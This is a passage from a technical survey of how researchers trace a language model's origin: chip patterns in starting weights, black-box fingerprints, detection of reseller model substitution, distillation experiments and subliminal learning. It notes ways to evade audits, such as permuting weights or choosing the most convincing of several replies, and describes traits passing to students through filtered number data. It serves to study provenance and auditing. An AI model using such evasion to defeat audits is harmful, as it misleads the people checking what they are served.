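| Company | Earlier model, matching Hopper | Newer model, matching Blackwell | Cores |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | V4-Flash (April 2026) | 148 |
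| | | V4-Pro (April 2026) | 152 |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) | Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 152 |
| | | Kimi K3.1-Pro (November 2026) | 152 |
| MiniMax | MiniMax-M2.7 (April 2026) | MiniMax-M3 (June 2026) | 148 |
| Ant Group | Ling-3.0-flash (August 2026) | Ling-3.1-flash (October 2026) | 152 |

The study has much better controls than the accusations against Huawei and Upstage. The developers of 24 models had disclosed their hardware, and the method's results matched every disclosure, though 24 is a small sample. One of these models is Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Ultra, which matched 152 cores; Nvidia names the GB200 for one phase of its training.

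The method's negative results are also reassuring. The newest readable models from Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun all matched Hopper, so the method does not find Blackwell in every recent Chinese model. It found no Nvidia pattern in LongCat-2.0, which Meituan says it trained entirely on another type of chip.

*Шесть нейросетей выдали тайну, которую их разработчики предпочли не раскрывать* (Antipov, 2026), a report for a Russian security news site, describes how DePue also generated starting weights on real chips. A B300 running standard PyTorch reproduced 461 of 469 selected rows of DeepSeek-V4-Flash with a correlation above 0.99, and 445 of them matched bit for bit. An H100 could not reproduce them. For Kimi K3, a GB200 reproduced all 13 surviving rows from the recovered seed. DePue did not run this test on the other four models.

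The one remaining alternative was AMD's MI300X, which also needs an export licence for China. It can be set to use only 148 or 152 of its processing units, and it then fills a matrix in the same order as a Blackwell chip. AMD and Nvidia chips carry out one of the calculations slightly differently, so DePue looked at 377 values in DeepSeek-V4-Flash where their results differ. The published weights matched Nvidia's result for 363 of these values and AMD's for none.

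This test was inconclusive for the other five models. Unemployment Labs considers AMD very unlikely for these, because a company would have had to configure a whole cluster of chips in an unusual way. This is sensible, but it is based on how engineers normally work rather than on the weights.

### From initialization to training

The pattern identifies the chip that generated the starting weights. A company could generate those weights on one machine and train the model on others. Unemployment Labs acknowledges this in its summary, but its list of findings calls the six models "Blackwell-trained" in places. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained* describes the study as strong evidence that the companies trained the models on Blackwell chips.

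This inference is plausible because developers have little reason to start a model on different hardware from the rest of the run. But most of Moonshot's Kimi K2.7-Code, one of the models in the study, still has the older Hopper pattern, while a small part matches a B200 or B300, which are newer Blackwell chips. Moonshot apparently took an existing model and added something to it on the newer hardware. So a Hopper pattern in most of a model's weights doesn't rule out later work on Blackwell, including for the recent models from Alibaba and Zhipu.

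The estimates of how many chips the companies used depend on the same inference. Unemployment Labs calculates that the training runs needed roughly 500 to 3,000 Blackwell chips each. The same arithmetic gives 2,000 to 2,500 chips for DeepSeek-V3, and DeepSeek disclosed that it used 2,048. However, the range for Kimi K3 is 1,000 to 8,000, and Antipov gives about 4,500, while the best estimate in the study's table is 2,000 to 3,000.

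The weights also contain no information about where the chips were. China Money Network's *China's AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026), published two days before the study, describes how Chinese companies rent Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centres. An investor quoted in the article said the export rules then in force restricted where a chip was shipped, not who used it. The article also cites a December 2025 report in The Information that DeepSeek had used thousands of smuggled chips. DeepSeek did not respond to that report, and Nvidia said it had seen no evidence of such smuggling, which it called "far-fetched". Even if DePue is right about every model, the result would be consistent with both smuggling and remote rental.

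DePue published the code and samples of the weights so that others could repeat some of the tests. Four days after the study came out, Antipov wrote that nobody had yet independently confirmed all of its conclusions. The physical match for DeepSeek-V4-Flash is the strongest result, since hundreds of rows are unlikely to agree bit for bit with the output of a B300 by accident.

### What a recovered seed could settle

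The study's two kinds of trace support the idea behind intrinsic fingerprints to different degrees. The rows that match bit for bit survived because training never changed them, so they aren't evidence of how well a trace withstands training. Someone copying the model could also overwrite them without harming it, since they belong to words the model doesn't use. The faint correlation in the other weights is more relevant, because those weights changed during a full commercial training run and still kept some relation to their starting values.

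A copier could probably hide this relation too. The search needs each weight to be in its original position, so shuffling or rotating the coordinates would defeat it in its present form. MDIR looks for such changes by comparing two models, but DePue's method has to find the right seed first.

A recovered seed could still be useful in a dispute. Kimi K3.1-Pro has the same seed as Kimi K3, and Unemployment Labs suggests that it may be K3 with further training. The shared seed could be a coincidence, but an investigator who knew the seed could regenerate the starting weights, subtract them from both models and compare what training added. A copy should share much of that with the original, far more than a separately trained model would.

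A developer who trained a model from scratch could publish the seed and code that generated its starting weights. Anyone with the right chip could then check whether the released model still shows traces of those weights. This would be harder to fake than a training log, because a developer who had copied a model would have to find a seed that happens to fit someone else's weights, or disclose the original one.

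The training chip might also be evidence, because Huawei says it built Pangu Pro MoE entirely on its own Ascend chips. An Nvidia pattern in Pangu's weights would be difficult to explain unless some of them came from another model. Finding no such pattern would prove little, since a new vocabulary could have removed the unused rows and long training could have made the pattern elsewhere too faint to detect.

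## Identifying a model's origin from its outputs

Cursor kept Composer 2's weights private, as many companies do with their best models, so outsiders can only ask the model questions and study its answers. That can be enough to show that a website is running a different model from the one it advertises. It is much harder to tell from answers whether a model descends from another or learned from it, because unrelated models can also give similar answers.

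### Answers to chosen questions

McGovern, Stureborg and colleagues (2025), in *Your Large Language Models are Leaving Fingerprints*, found that simple classifiers can recognize a model by how often it uses certain words and grammatical forms. The 13-billion-weight and 65-billion-weight versions of LLaMA have similar styles even though Meta trained them separately, so a shared style does not imply shared weights.

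LLMmap (2025) sends a model a few carefully chosen questions and uses a neural network to turn the answers into a vector. It then measures the distance between this vector and those of known models. One weakness is that the same question can produce different answers, because chatbots normally pick each token at random, in proportion to its probability. In *From Textual Outputs to Probabilistic Signatures*, Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026) found that earlier methods of this kind became less accurate as the randomness increased.

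Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) reduce this noise in *KBF* by asking about facts at the edge of a model's knowledge. Most models know the common facts, and their answers about very obscure ones change from one attempt to the next. For some facts in between, one model may give the same answer every time, sometimes a wrong one, while others answer differently. On such questions, four models repeated their own answers 84 to 93 per cent of the time and matched one another's answers 44 to 79 per cent of the time.

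KBF first measures how often the real model contradicts its own recorded answers, and takes a cautious upper limit $p_0$ for that rate. If $k$ of a suspect service's $n$ answers differ from the record, the p-value is

$$p=\sum_{i=k}^{n}\binom{n}{i}p_0^{\,i}(1-p_0)^{n-i}$$

For example, if the limit is 20 per cent and 35 of 100 answers differ, the p-value is below 0.001. In a test with 16 commercial models, KBF detected all 155 substitutions by a model in the same or a lower price class. It raised no false alarms in 16 checks of a model against itself, but a method with a false positive rate of 17 per cent would also do this about one time in twenty. Fang and colleagues also checked 28 services on six resale platforms and found that seven didn't match the advertised model.

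KBF tests whether two services run the same model, not whether one model was derived from the other. If fine-tuning changed enough of a copy's factual answers, KBF would report the copy as a different model.

### Next-token choices

Another approach compares what two models would write next after the same text. PhyloLM uses the similarity of models' outputs to arrange them in a family tree. *TokenPrint*, published in August 2026, tested a version of its measure that works on next-token probabilities. For each prompt, it calculates

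$$B=\sum_t\sqrt{P_A(t)\,P_B(t)}$$

where $P_A(t)$ and $P_B(t)$ are the probabilities that models $A$ and $B$ give to token $t$. The final score is the average over all prompts. If model $A$ gives two tokens probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and model $B$ gives both 0.5, then $B$ is 0.95. Identical probabilities would give 1.

TokenPrint's own method ignores the exact probabilities. It gives both models 250 prompts, lists the 20 most likely next tokens for each, and measures how much the lists overlap:

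$$S=\frac{1}{250}\sum_{q}\frac{|F_A(q)\cap F_B(q)|}{|F_A(q)\cup F_B(q)|}$$

Here $F_A(q)$ is model $A$'s list for prompt $q$. If two lists share ten tokens, they contain 30 different tokens between them, and the prompt scores 10/30, or 0.33. Some tokens are likely after almost any text, so TokenPrint also measures the overlap between lists for different prompts and subtracts it.

The test covered 32 open models from nine families:

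| Relationship | Pairs | Score | Score after subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same training data, separate weights | 3 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| Fine-tuned model and its base | 3 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Same developer, next generation | 30 | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| No known relationship | 418 | 0.22 | 0.17 |

The top row compares three sizes of Pythia, all trained on the same text in the same order. They resemble each other more than the fine-tuned models resemble their bases, so a high score isn't proof that two models share weights. However, the second row has only three pairs, each comparing a Qwen or Llama model with a version that DeepSeek had changed considerably by training it on answers from R1. Alibaba's instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-32B scored 0.81 against its base.

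The effect of shared data also appears across companies and designs. RWKV-4-Pile, which isn't a transformer, was trained on The Pile, as Pythia was. At the final output, the two scored 0.43 after the subtraction, compared with 0.15 for unrelated models. The resemblance develops early. Two Pythia models already scored 0.25 after 0.7 per cent of their training, when the right answer was among their 20 most likely tokens for only 2 per cent of the factual prompts.

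The scores in the table come from a layer near the end of each model, which an outsider can't read. Using only the final output, TokenPrint recognized pairs from the same group with an AUC of 0.90, or 0.87 using only the five most likely tokens. On a smaller set of 26 models, its AUC was 0.94, compared with 0.77 for PhyloLM's measure. But many models in a group come from one developer in different sizes and share no weights, so these figures measure how well the method recognizes similar models, not whether it can tell that one was derived from another. The method also needs the most likely tokens, and many commercial services return only the finished text.

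### How answers change with the question

ZeroPrint, which Shao and colleagues first published in October 2025, needs only the text of a model's answers to slightly reworded questions. Suppose one vector represents the meaning of the question and another the meaning of the answer. For small changes $\Delta x$ in the question and $\Delta y$ in the answer,

$$\Delta y\approx J\,\Delta x$$

The Jacobian matrix $J$ contains the gradients of the answer vector with respect to the question vector. ZeroPrint estimates $J$ by replacing some words in the question with others of similar meaning, recording how both vectors change, and fitting a regression. It then compares the two models' matrices.

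To see how this works, imagine that each vector has only one number. If two rewordings move the question by 0.1 and −0.2, and the answer moves by 0.3 and −0.5, the best-fitting slope is

$$J=\frac{0.1\times0.3+0.2\times0.5}{0.1^2+0.2^2}=2.6$$

Shao and colleagues justify using gradients by analysing a single network unit, $y=f(wx+k)$. Its gradient with respect to $x$ is $w\,f'(wx+k)$, which has the weight $w$ as a factor, whereas the output depends on $w$ only through the non-linear function $f$. They prove, with a simplifying approximation, that the gradient has more than four times as much Fisher information about $w$ as the output. Fisher information measures how precisely $w$ can be estimated from an observation.

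The proof assumes that the investigator can observe the gradient itself. ZeroPrint has to estimate the gradient from the model's answers, so the estimate can't contain any information that the answers don't. The estimate may still be useful because it filters out some of what all models' answers have in common, but this has to be tested. On LeaFBench, ZeroPrint improved only slightly on older methods.

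### Using the original model to judge the answers

The best recent results come from TOPF, which Yang and colleagues published in November 2026. An investigator collects answers from the suspect model and calculates how probable each token is under the original model and under three unrelated reference models. A derived model tends to produce tokens that are also likely under the original, even if its wording changes from one attempt to the next.

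A small neural network turns these probabilities into a vector $z$. TOPF compares $z$ with $c_m$, the average vector for each model $m$, where $s$ is the original:

$$\mathrm{Score}=\frac{e^{\kappa\cos(z,c_s)}}{\sum_m e^{\kappa\cos(z,c_m)}}\,\cos(z,c_s)$$

The fraction is high if the suspect is closer to the original than to the reference models, and the constant $\kappa$ controls how sharply the fraction changes with that difference. The last factor keeps the score low if the suspect isn't close to any of these models.

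Yang and colleagues tested altered versions of six models. The table shows the percentage of derived models that each method detected at a false positive rate of 3 per cent. It includes HuRef, which uses the weights, for comparison.

| Original model | LLMmap | ZeroPrint | TOPF | HuRef |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 76 | 39 | 93 | 92 |
| Qwen3-8B | 39 | 41 | 89 | 92 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51 | 41 | 90 | 91 |
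| Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct | 41 | 43 | 54 | 90 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 43 | 43 | 100 | 90 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 41 | 52 | 87 | 89 |

TOPF did about as well as HuRef on five of the six models. On Llama 3.1 it found only 54 per cent, while TRAP, an older black-box method, found 74 per cent. As in LeaFBench, some of the suspects are the original weights with a new system prompt or retrieved documents, so the test is weaker evidence of how well these methods identify heavily retrained copies.

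TOPF also requires the original model's weights, so Anthropic could use it to check whether a chatbot derives from Claude, but an outsider could not. TOPF might well identify a distilled student as a derived model, because a good student would also choose tokens to which its teacher assigns high probability. Yang and colleagues don't list students of the original model among their suspect models.

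### Recognizing a distilled student

Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, tried to measure how much well-known models had learned from other models. They used prompts designed to break a model's usual behaviour and counted how often its answers contained false information about the model, such as that Anthropic had developed it. GLM-4-Plus, Qwen-Max and DeepSeek-V3 gave such answers most often, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet almost never did.

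This probably depends more on how thoroughly a developer has trained a model to give its own name. On a strict version of the measure, Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.208 before instruction tuning and 0.001 afterwards. Lee and colleagues conclude that base models are more distilled, but the tuned model started from the base model's weights, so tuning more likely just taught it what to answer. A model's self-identification is poor evidence of its origin in any case. In *Contagious Fingerprints*, Tian (2026) found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash identified itself as ChatGPT in 64 per cent of new conversations, and that a system prompt could make every substitute model identify itself as the advertised one.

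Lee and colleagues also had a language model rate how closely other models' answers resembled GPT-4o's, on a scale from 1 to 5. Qwen-Max scored 4.17, DeepSeek-V3 4.10 and Llama 3.1-70B 3.63. An earlier version of GPT-4o scored 4.24, only slightly higher than Qwen-Max. Distillation alone probably doesn't explain such a small gap, so the scale may partly measure what good answers have in common.

A narrower test looks for the questions that a student's developer used. Zhang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Distillation Data from Reasoning Models*, noticed that students tend to be more certain of their wording when they answer a question from their training set. Their score uses the probability $p_i$ that the student gives to each of the first $M$ tokens of its own answer:

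$$S=\frac1E\sum_{i=1}^{M}\max(0,\tau-p_i)^{\alpha}$$

Here $\tau$ is a high reference probability, $E$ is the number of tokens that fall below it, and $\alpha$ adjusts the influence of large gaps. With $\tau=0.95$ and $\alpha=1$, token probabilities of 0.99, 0.90 and 0.55 give a score of $(0.05+0.40)/2=0.225$. Probabilities of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.93 give a score of 0.02, which suggests that the student has seen the question before.

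Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on a public set of reasoning examples called S1 and held back a fifth of the questions. The score distinguished the training questions from the held-out ones with an AUC of 0.918, and it detected 47 per cent of the training questions at a false positive rate of 1 per cent. A positive result doesn't identify the teacher, though, because students of two different teachers could both test positive on the same question, and so presumably could a model trained on human answers.

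*Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation* (2026) defines successful imitation by a test in which a judge with a limited number of questions and limited computing power has to decide whether an answer came from the teacher or the student. The student passes if no such judge can beat chance by more than a set margin. In experiments with Qwen and Llama models, distillation made students harder to tell from their teachers, but the judges could still do it.

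*Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (2025) uses the student's weights and considers a multiple-choice version of the problem, in which the investigator picks the most likely teacher from a list. Because the investigator must pick one, the answer will be wrong if the real teacher isn't on the list. *Leave It to the Experts* (2025) assumes only that the investigator can query the student and the suspected teacher.

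An owner can get much stronger evidence by watermarking a model in advance. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) describes a watermark that student models pick up from their teacher's text. The detector flagged 79 and 81 per cent of the texts by students of two watermarked teachers, and about 1.4 per cent of the texts by students of unmarked ones. Because the watermark has to be added deliberately, this method can't identify students of a teacher whose developer never added one.

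None of these studies tests whether a method can tell a distilled student from a derived model. DeepSeek's R1 students come closest to a suitable test, because they started from Qwen's or Llama's weights and were trained on R1's answers. When TokenPrint compared five of them with 33 other models, each student's base was always among the two most similar models, but ranked first only once. For the 14-billion-weight student, another R1 student with a different Qwen base ranked first. R1 wasn't among the candidates, so we can't tell whether the students resemble their teacher more than their base. A better test would train one model from random weights and one copy of the teacher until their answers were equally similar to the teacher's, then check whether any method could tell them apart.

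### Similar answers from unrelated models

The main objection to all these methods is that language models may give similar answers without sharing an origin. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests and collected 50 answers per request from each. They converted the answers into vectors that represent meaning and compared the vectors. Answers by different models to the same request had average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. The similarity between DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o was 0.81, and their descriptions of a phone case shared whole phrases.

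These numbers look less striking with a suitable comparison. Jiang and colleagues give random pairs of answers as a reference, with similarities between 0.1 and 0.2, but such pairs usually concern different topics. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) instead compares answers to the same request that express different ideas. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 per cent of them scored above 0.8, which the original study treats as a sign of convergence. The original study's pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains. Jiang and colleagues also state in the current version of their paper that random pairs aren't a matched baseline.

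Models can have the same ideas and still write in recognizable styles. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues asked five models to name the developer behind stories, news articles and opinion pieces by 34 models, without giving them a list of candidates (*Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, preprint, December 2026). Claude Fable 5.2 correctly named the developer for 99.8 per cent of the texts by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models, but for only 35 per cent of those by models from eight other companies.

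Some of the errors might be signs of distillation. The three best detectors attributed at least 89 per cent of the texts by Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 to Claude. This fits Anthropic's accusations that both companies trained on Claude's answers, but a detector may also name a familiar model when its training data doesn't cover the new one. Kimi K3 appeared in July 2026, a month after Fable 5.2's knowledge cutoff. Claude Opus 5.5 also attributed 88 per cent of the texts by the older Kimi K2 to Claude, although it found few of Claude's typical traits in them.

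The result for Kimi K3 is harder to explain as a guess. The detectors noted Claude's dry wit in Kimi K3's texts, and one also noted Claude's habit of putting spaces around dashes. They found these traits far less often in earlier Kimi models. Fable 5.2 correctly attributed 93 per cent of the texts by Kimi K2.5, so Moonshot's style seems to have changed. Desai and colleagues found similar shifts with a statistical analysis of style that didn't rely on the detectors' guesses.

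Without dates or training records, even a real resemblance between models' outputs can't show which model learned from the other, or whether both learned from a third source. In July 2026 a claim circulated that Claude Fable 5 resembled Kimi and Qwen models, which would suggest copying in the opposite direction. But the public web contains text by all of these models, so a developer who trains on web pages will pick some of it up without querying a competitor's model. Jiang and colleagues also mention synthetic text in training data as a possible cause of the similarities they found.

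### Style that passes between models in a conversation

A model can take on another's style without any training. Tian studied companies that resell access to expensive models. Such a company could answer the first four turns of a conversation with the model it advertises and then switch to a cheaper one. The cheaper model receives the conversation so far and continues in much the same style.

Tian trained a classifier to recognize models by their text and set it to wrongly flag about 5 per cent of genuine replies. When DeepSeek V4.1 Flash wrote a whole conversation, the classifier flagged 97 per cent of its replies as not coming from Claude Sonnet 5.5. When DeepSeek took over a conversation that Sonnet had started, this fell to 72 per cent. When the advertised model was Claude Haiku 5.5, a cheaper model from the same company, the rate fell from 87 to 54 per cent. The drop was much smaller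 when the advertised model was GPT-6.1 Sol.

Training the classifier on conversations with a switch raised detection of DeepSeek to 83 per cent but did not improve detection of MiniMax M3, which was not in the training data.

To find the cause, Tian changed the earlier turns but kept the next question the same. Much of the effect disappeared when another model reworded those turns. When a third model rewrote them in its own style, the substitute's replies became more like that third model's. Copying explained little of the effect, since only 1.3 per cent of DeepSeek's eight-word sequences appeared earlier in the conversation.

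Long conversations also change the advertised model's own answers. In a new conversation, Gemma-3-27B nearly always picks 3 when asked for a random digit, but late in a long one it usually picks 7. A test that compared answers to such questions with those from new conversations wrongly flagged Gemma in every long conversation and Sonnet in 28 per cent of them.

Tian's solution, LINEUP, gives the real model the same conversation. An auditor sends the history to the official service $m$ times and checks where the suspect reply ranks among the official ones:

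$$u=\frac{N_{<}+V(N_{=}+1)}{m+1}$$

Here $N_{<}$ is the number of official replies that look less like the advertised model than the suspect reply does, $N_{=}$ is the number of ties, and $V$ is a random number between 0 and 1. If the service is honest, $u$ is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. With four official replies, a suspect reply that ranks last has a $u$ somewhere between 0 and 0.2, so one turn rarely proves anything. LINEUP therefore combines $k$ turns:

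$$T=-2\sum_{t=1}^{k}\ln u_t$$

If $u$ is 0.1 on every turn, $T$ is 9.2 after two turns, just below the 5 per cent cut-off of 9.5. After four turns $T$ is 18.4, well above the cut-off, which has risen to 15.5.

In tests on Sonnet and Sol, LINEUP wrongly flagged 5.6 per cent of honest sessions and caught 81 per cent of substitutions after four turns. Four turns with Sonnet required 16 official replies and cost about 45 cents. An ordinary classifier caught 77 per cent of substitutions when Tian set its cut-off using recent honest sessions of the same kind, so most of the benefit seems to come from comparing similar conversations. The official replies also have to be collected close to the time of the session. In an earlier run that used replies collected two to four days later, LINEUP rejected three of 24 honest sessions.

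A reseller who knows how the auditor scores replies can generate several and send the most convincing one. In tests on open models, choosing from eight replies lowered the detection rate from 90 to 78 per cent, but a version of LINEUP that compares the replies' vectors still detected every substitution.

LINEUP works because the auditor can put the real model in exactly the same situation as the suspect. To test for distillation in the same way, the auditor would need a second version of the suspect trained without the supposed teacher's answers, which usually only the suspect's developer could produce.

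## Experiments on copying behaviour by training on outputs

Researchers who train a student themselves know exactly what it learned from, so they can measure how much of the teacher's behaviour it picks up. Their results range from almost complete failure to scores close to the teacher's, partly because they define a successful copy differently.

### What counts as a successful copy

Style is the easiest thing to copy. A student may match its teacher's tone, length and layout and still get the facts wrong. A more useful student also matches the teacher's scores on the tasks its developer collected the teacher's answers for. Matching the teacher on other tasks is harder, but a replacement for the teacher must do so because users ask about all sorts of things.

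The strictest standard for copying behaviour is that the student gives the same response as the teacher to every input. Since language models pick tokens at random, this means the student must give every possible response the same probability as the teacher. Equal test scores are a much weaker standard. Two models that each answer 70 per cent of an exam correctly might fail on entirely different questions, in which case one would be right and the other wrong on 60 per cent of the exam.

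Researchers can't check every input, so they compare answers to a sample of new prompts. *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation* trained the students on 4,000 of the teacher's answers and tested them on prompts they had not seen, and the judges could still tell the students from the teacher.

### Training on text and training on probabilities

Suppose the teacher has answered a prompt $x$ with a text $y$. An outsider can train the student to give each token of that text a high probability, by minimizing

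$$\mathcal L_{\text{text}}=-\sum_t\log q(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

Here $q$ is the student's probability for token $y_t$, given the prompt and the earlier tokens. This is ordinary fine-tuning on text generated by a model. *SODA* (2026) describes it as the standard way to learn from proprietary models such as GPT-5 or Claude, which give outsiders only text.

Someone who has the teacher's weights can also use the probability $p$ that the teacher gives to every token $v$ in the vocabulary:

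$$\mathcal L_{\text{full}}=\sum_t\sum_v p(v\mid x,y_{<t})\,\log\frac{p(v\mid x,y_{<t})}{q(v\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

The inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero only if the two models assign identical probabilities. Developers often flatten both sets of probabilities first, so that the student learns more from the teacher's less likely choices, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains.

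Both objectives lead to the same place. At any one position, the average text loss over the teacher's possible choices is

$$-\sum_v p(v)\log q(v)=H(p)+\sum_v p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

The first term on the right, $H(p)$, measures the teacher's own uncertainty, which the student can't change. With unlimited samples, an outsider would therefore minimize the same divergence as someone with full access.

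Each text reveals more to someone with full access to the teacher than to an outsider. If the teacher gives "cat" a probability of 0.7, "dog" 0.2 and "fox" 0.1, someone with full access sees all three numbers, while an outsider sees only one sampled word. After 100 samples, the outsider's estimate for "fox" would still typically be off by about 0.03, and a language model produces a distribution like this for every token.

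### Early attempts to imitate ChatGPT

In the spring of 2023, many developers believed that training a small open model on a few thousand of ChatGPT's answers could bring it close to ChatGPT's level. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, using GPT-2 (1.5 billion weights) and LLaMA (7 and 13 billion). They trained the models on 0.3 million to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online and other public ChatGPT answers.

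At first the students looked excellent. About 70 crowd workers compared their answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which was which, and rated about 70 per cent of the best student's answers as equal or better. The students had also become much more like ChatGPT in style:

| | LLaMA | LLaMA after 150 million tokens | A second answer from ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 81% | 83% |
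| Adds a summary when ChatGPT does | 2% | 48% | 55% |
| Sounds authoritative | 57% | 98% | 98% |

The last column shows how consistent ChatGPT is with itself. On two of the three measures, the student was about as similar to ChatGPT as ChatGPT was to itself.

But the students did no better than their base models on tests of general knowledge and programming, and more imitation data didn't help. On Natural Questions, a test of facts that people look up, the broad imitation data even made them worse. Gudibande and colleagues then asked ChatGPT to write 6,000 short questions and answers resembling the test, and trained other students on those:

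| Training data | LLaMA-7B | LLaMA-13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad conversations | 10 | 15 |
| Questions resembling the test | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31, so the targeted questions closed 36 per cent of the smaller model's gap with ChatGPT and 64 per cent of the larger one's. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that copying one narrow ability is feasible, but that a broad copy would need a far larger and more varied dataset or a better base model. In their view, a little fine-tuning mostly teaches a model to use knowledge it already has.

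The Natural Questions scores probably exaggerate both effects. The test requires an exact match with a short reference answer, so a student that has learned to chat could lose points without losing any knowledge. The targeted examples taught the students to answer in a few words, which could raise their scores even if they learned no new facts. The flat results on the other tests are harder to explain this way. They justified scepticism about the small imitation models of 2023, but could not show what would happen with better base models, more data or a different kind of answer.

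### Students of DeepSeek-R1

All three had changed by January 2025, when DeepSeek published R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. DeepSeek had trained it mainly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training makes it more likely to repeat attempts that earned a reward, for example for a correct final answer. DeepSeek then fine-tuned six smaller Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 samples generated with R1, using only the text and no reinforcement learning.

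The table gives results from *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). AIME is a mathematics competition for school students, MATH-500 is a set of easier competition problems, GPQA is a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, and LiveCodeBench is a programming test. All figures are percentages of problems solved in one attempt.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
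| Student, Qwen 32B | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B with reinforcement learning instead | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Student, Qwen 7B | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Student, Qwen 1.5B | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

The 32-billion-weight student came within 10 percentage points of its teacher on all four tests. The third row is the most informative comparison, because DeepSeek trained that model from the same Qwen base, using more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning instead of R1's text. The student beat that model on every test, including by 25.6 points on AIME.

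This shows how much less compute it takes to learn from a finished teacher than to repeat its training. It does not show that imitation is the better method overall, because R1 first had to be trained with reinforcement learning. DeepSeek also expected that reinforcement learning after distillation would have improved the students further.

DeepSeek reports that the students outperform the ordinary instruction-tuned versions of the models they started from. The closest comparison it gives is with an older Qwen model, Qwen2-Math-7B-Instruct, which solved 7.9 per cent of the AIME problems, and 22.3 per cent after reinforcement learning. The 7-billion-weight R1 student solved 55.5 per cent, though some of that difference presumably comes from its newer base model.

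Copying can be uneven. The smallest student, with 1.5 billion weights, did much better than GPT-4o at mathematics but worse at science and programming. On GPQA, a science test where guessing gives about 25 per cent, it scored only 33.8 per cent. It seems to have learned from R1's text how to work through calculations, but a model that small has little room for scientific facts.

Far fewer examples can be enough for mathematics. The S1 set from the previous section contains only 1,000 questions with worked reasoning, yet training on it made Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct much better at competition problems. A thousand solutions can't contain much mathematics, so Qwen must already have had most of the knowledge. This fits the explanation by Gudibande and colleagues, although the result is far more useful than anything they found. A base model that knows enough can improve a lot by learning how to use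 that knowledge.

### What a teacher adds during pretraining

The R1 students started from capable models. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, instead distilled students from random starting weights, using the teacher's full probabilities. Their models had between 143 million and 12.6 billion weights, and they trained them on up to 512 billion tokens of web text. They compared the students with models of the same size that had learned directly from text, whose loss follows the formula

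$$L(N,D)=E+\left(\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}\right)^{\gamma}$$

Here $N$ is the number of weights, $D$ is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are positive constants fitted to experiments. More data shrinks the second fraction towards zero but doesn't change the first, so a small model can't predict text as well as a large one however long it trains.

Busbridge and colleagues found that distillation can't produce a lower loss than ordinary training if both have enough data or computing power. Distillation reaches the same loss faster if the amount of student training stays below a threshold that grows with the student's size, and if the teacher already exists or will have other uses. Someone who copies another company's model meets the second condition because the teacher already exists.

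The teacher's size and training data affected the student only through their effect on the teacher's loss. A better teacher produced a better student up to a point, after which further improvement in the teacher made the student worse, an effect known as the capacity gap. Some students predicted text better than their teachers, so a teacher's ability isn't a strict upper limit on its student's.

These results apply only partly to an outsider, who lacks the full probabilities. Busbridge and colleagues also measured how well a student predicts ordinary web text, which is weak evidence of whether it can reason like R1.

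Distillation during pretraining may also help a student more with unfamiliar material than its loss on familiar text suggests. In *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026), a teacher with 0.7 billion weights made a student 0.3 per cent worse at predicting text like its training data, but 1.6 per cent better on other text and 0.7 per cent better on practical tasks. The improvement on other text reached 8.9 per cent in the best cases. Copying can therefore extend beyond the material in the training set, although the 2023 results might suggest otherwise. These are still modest gains in prediction rather than a broad transfer of skills.

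### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A student can also pick up something that its training text doesn't appear to contain. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues described this effect, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment, mainly with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct:

1. They told the teacher that it loved a certain animal, such as wolves.
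2. They asked it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers, and threw out every answer that contained anything else.
3. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on 10,000 of the remaining answers, without the instruction about the animal.
4. They asked the student questions such as what its favourite animal was.

The model mentioned wolves in 8.9 per cent of its answers before training on the numbers and in up to 50.4 per cent afterwards.

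The result depends heavily on the method of fine-tuning. Nief and colleagues used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes a weight matrix $W_0$ and adds the product of two thin matrices:

$$W=W_0+\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

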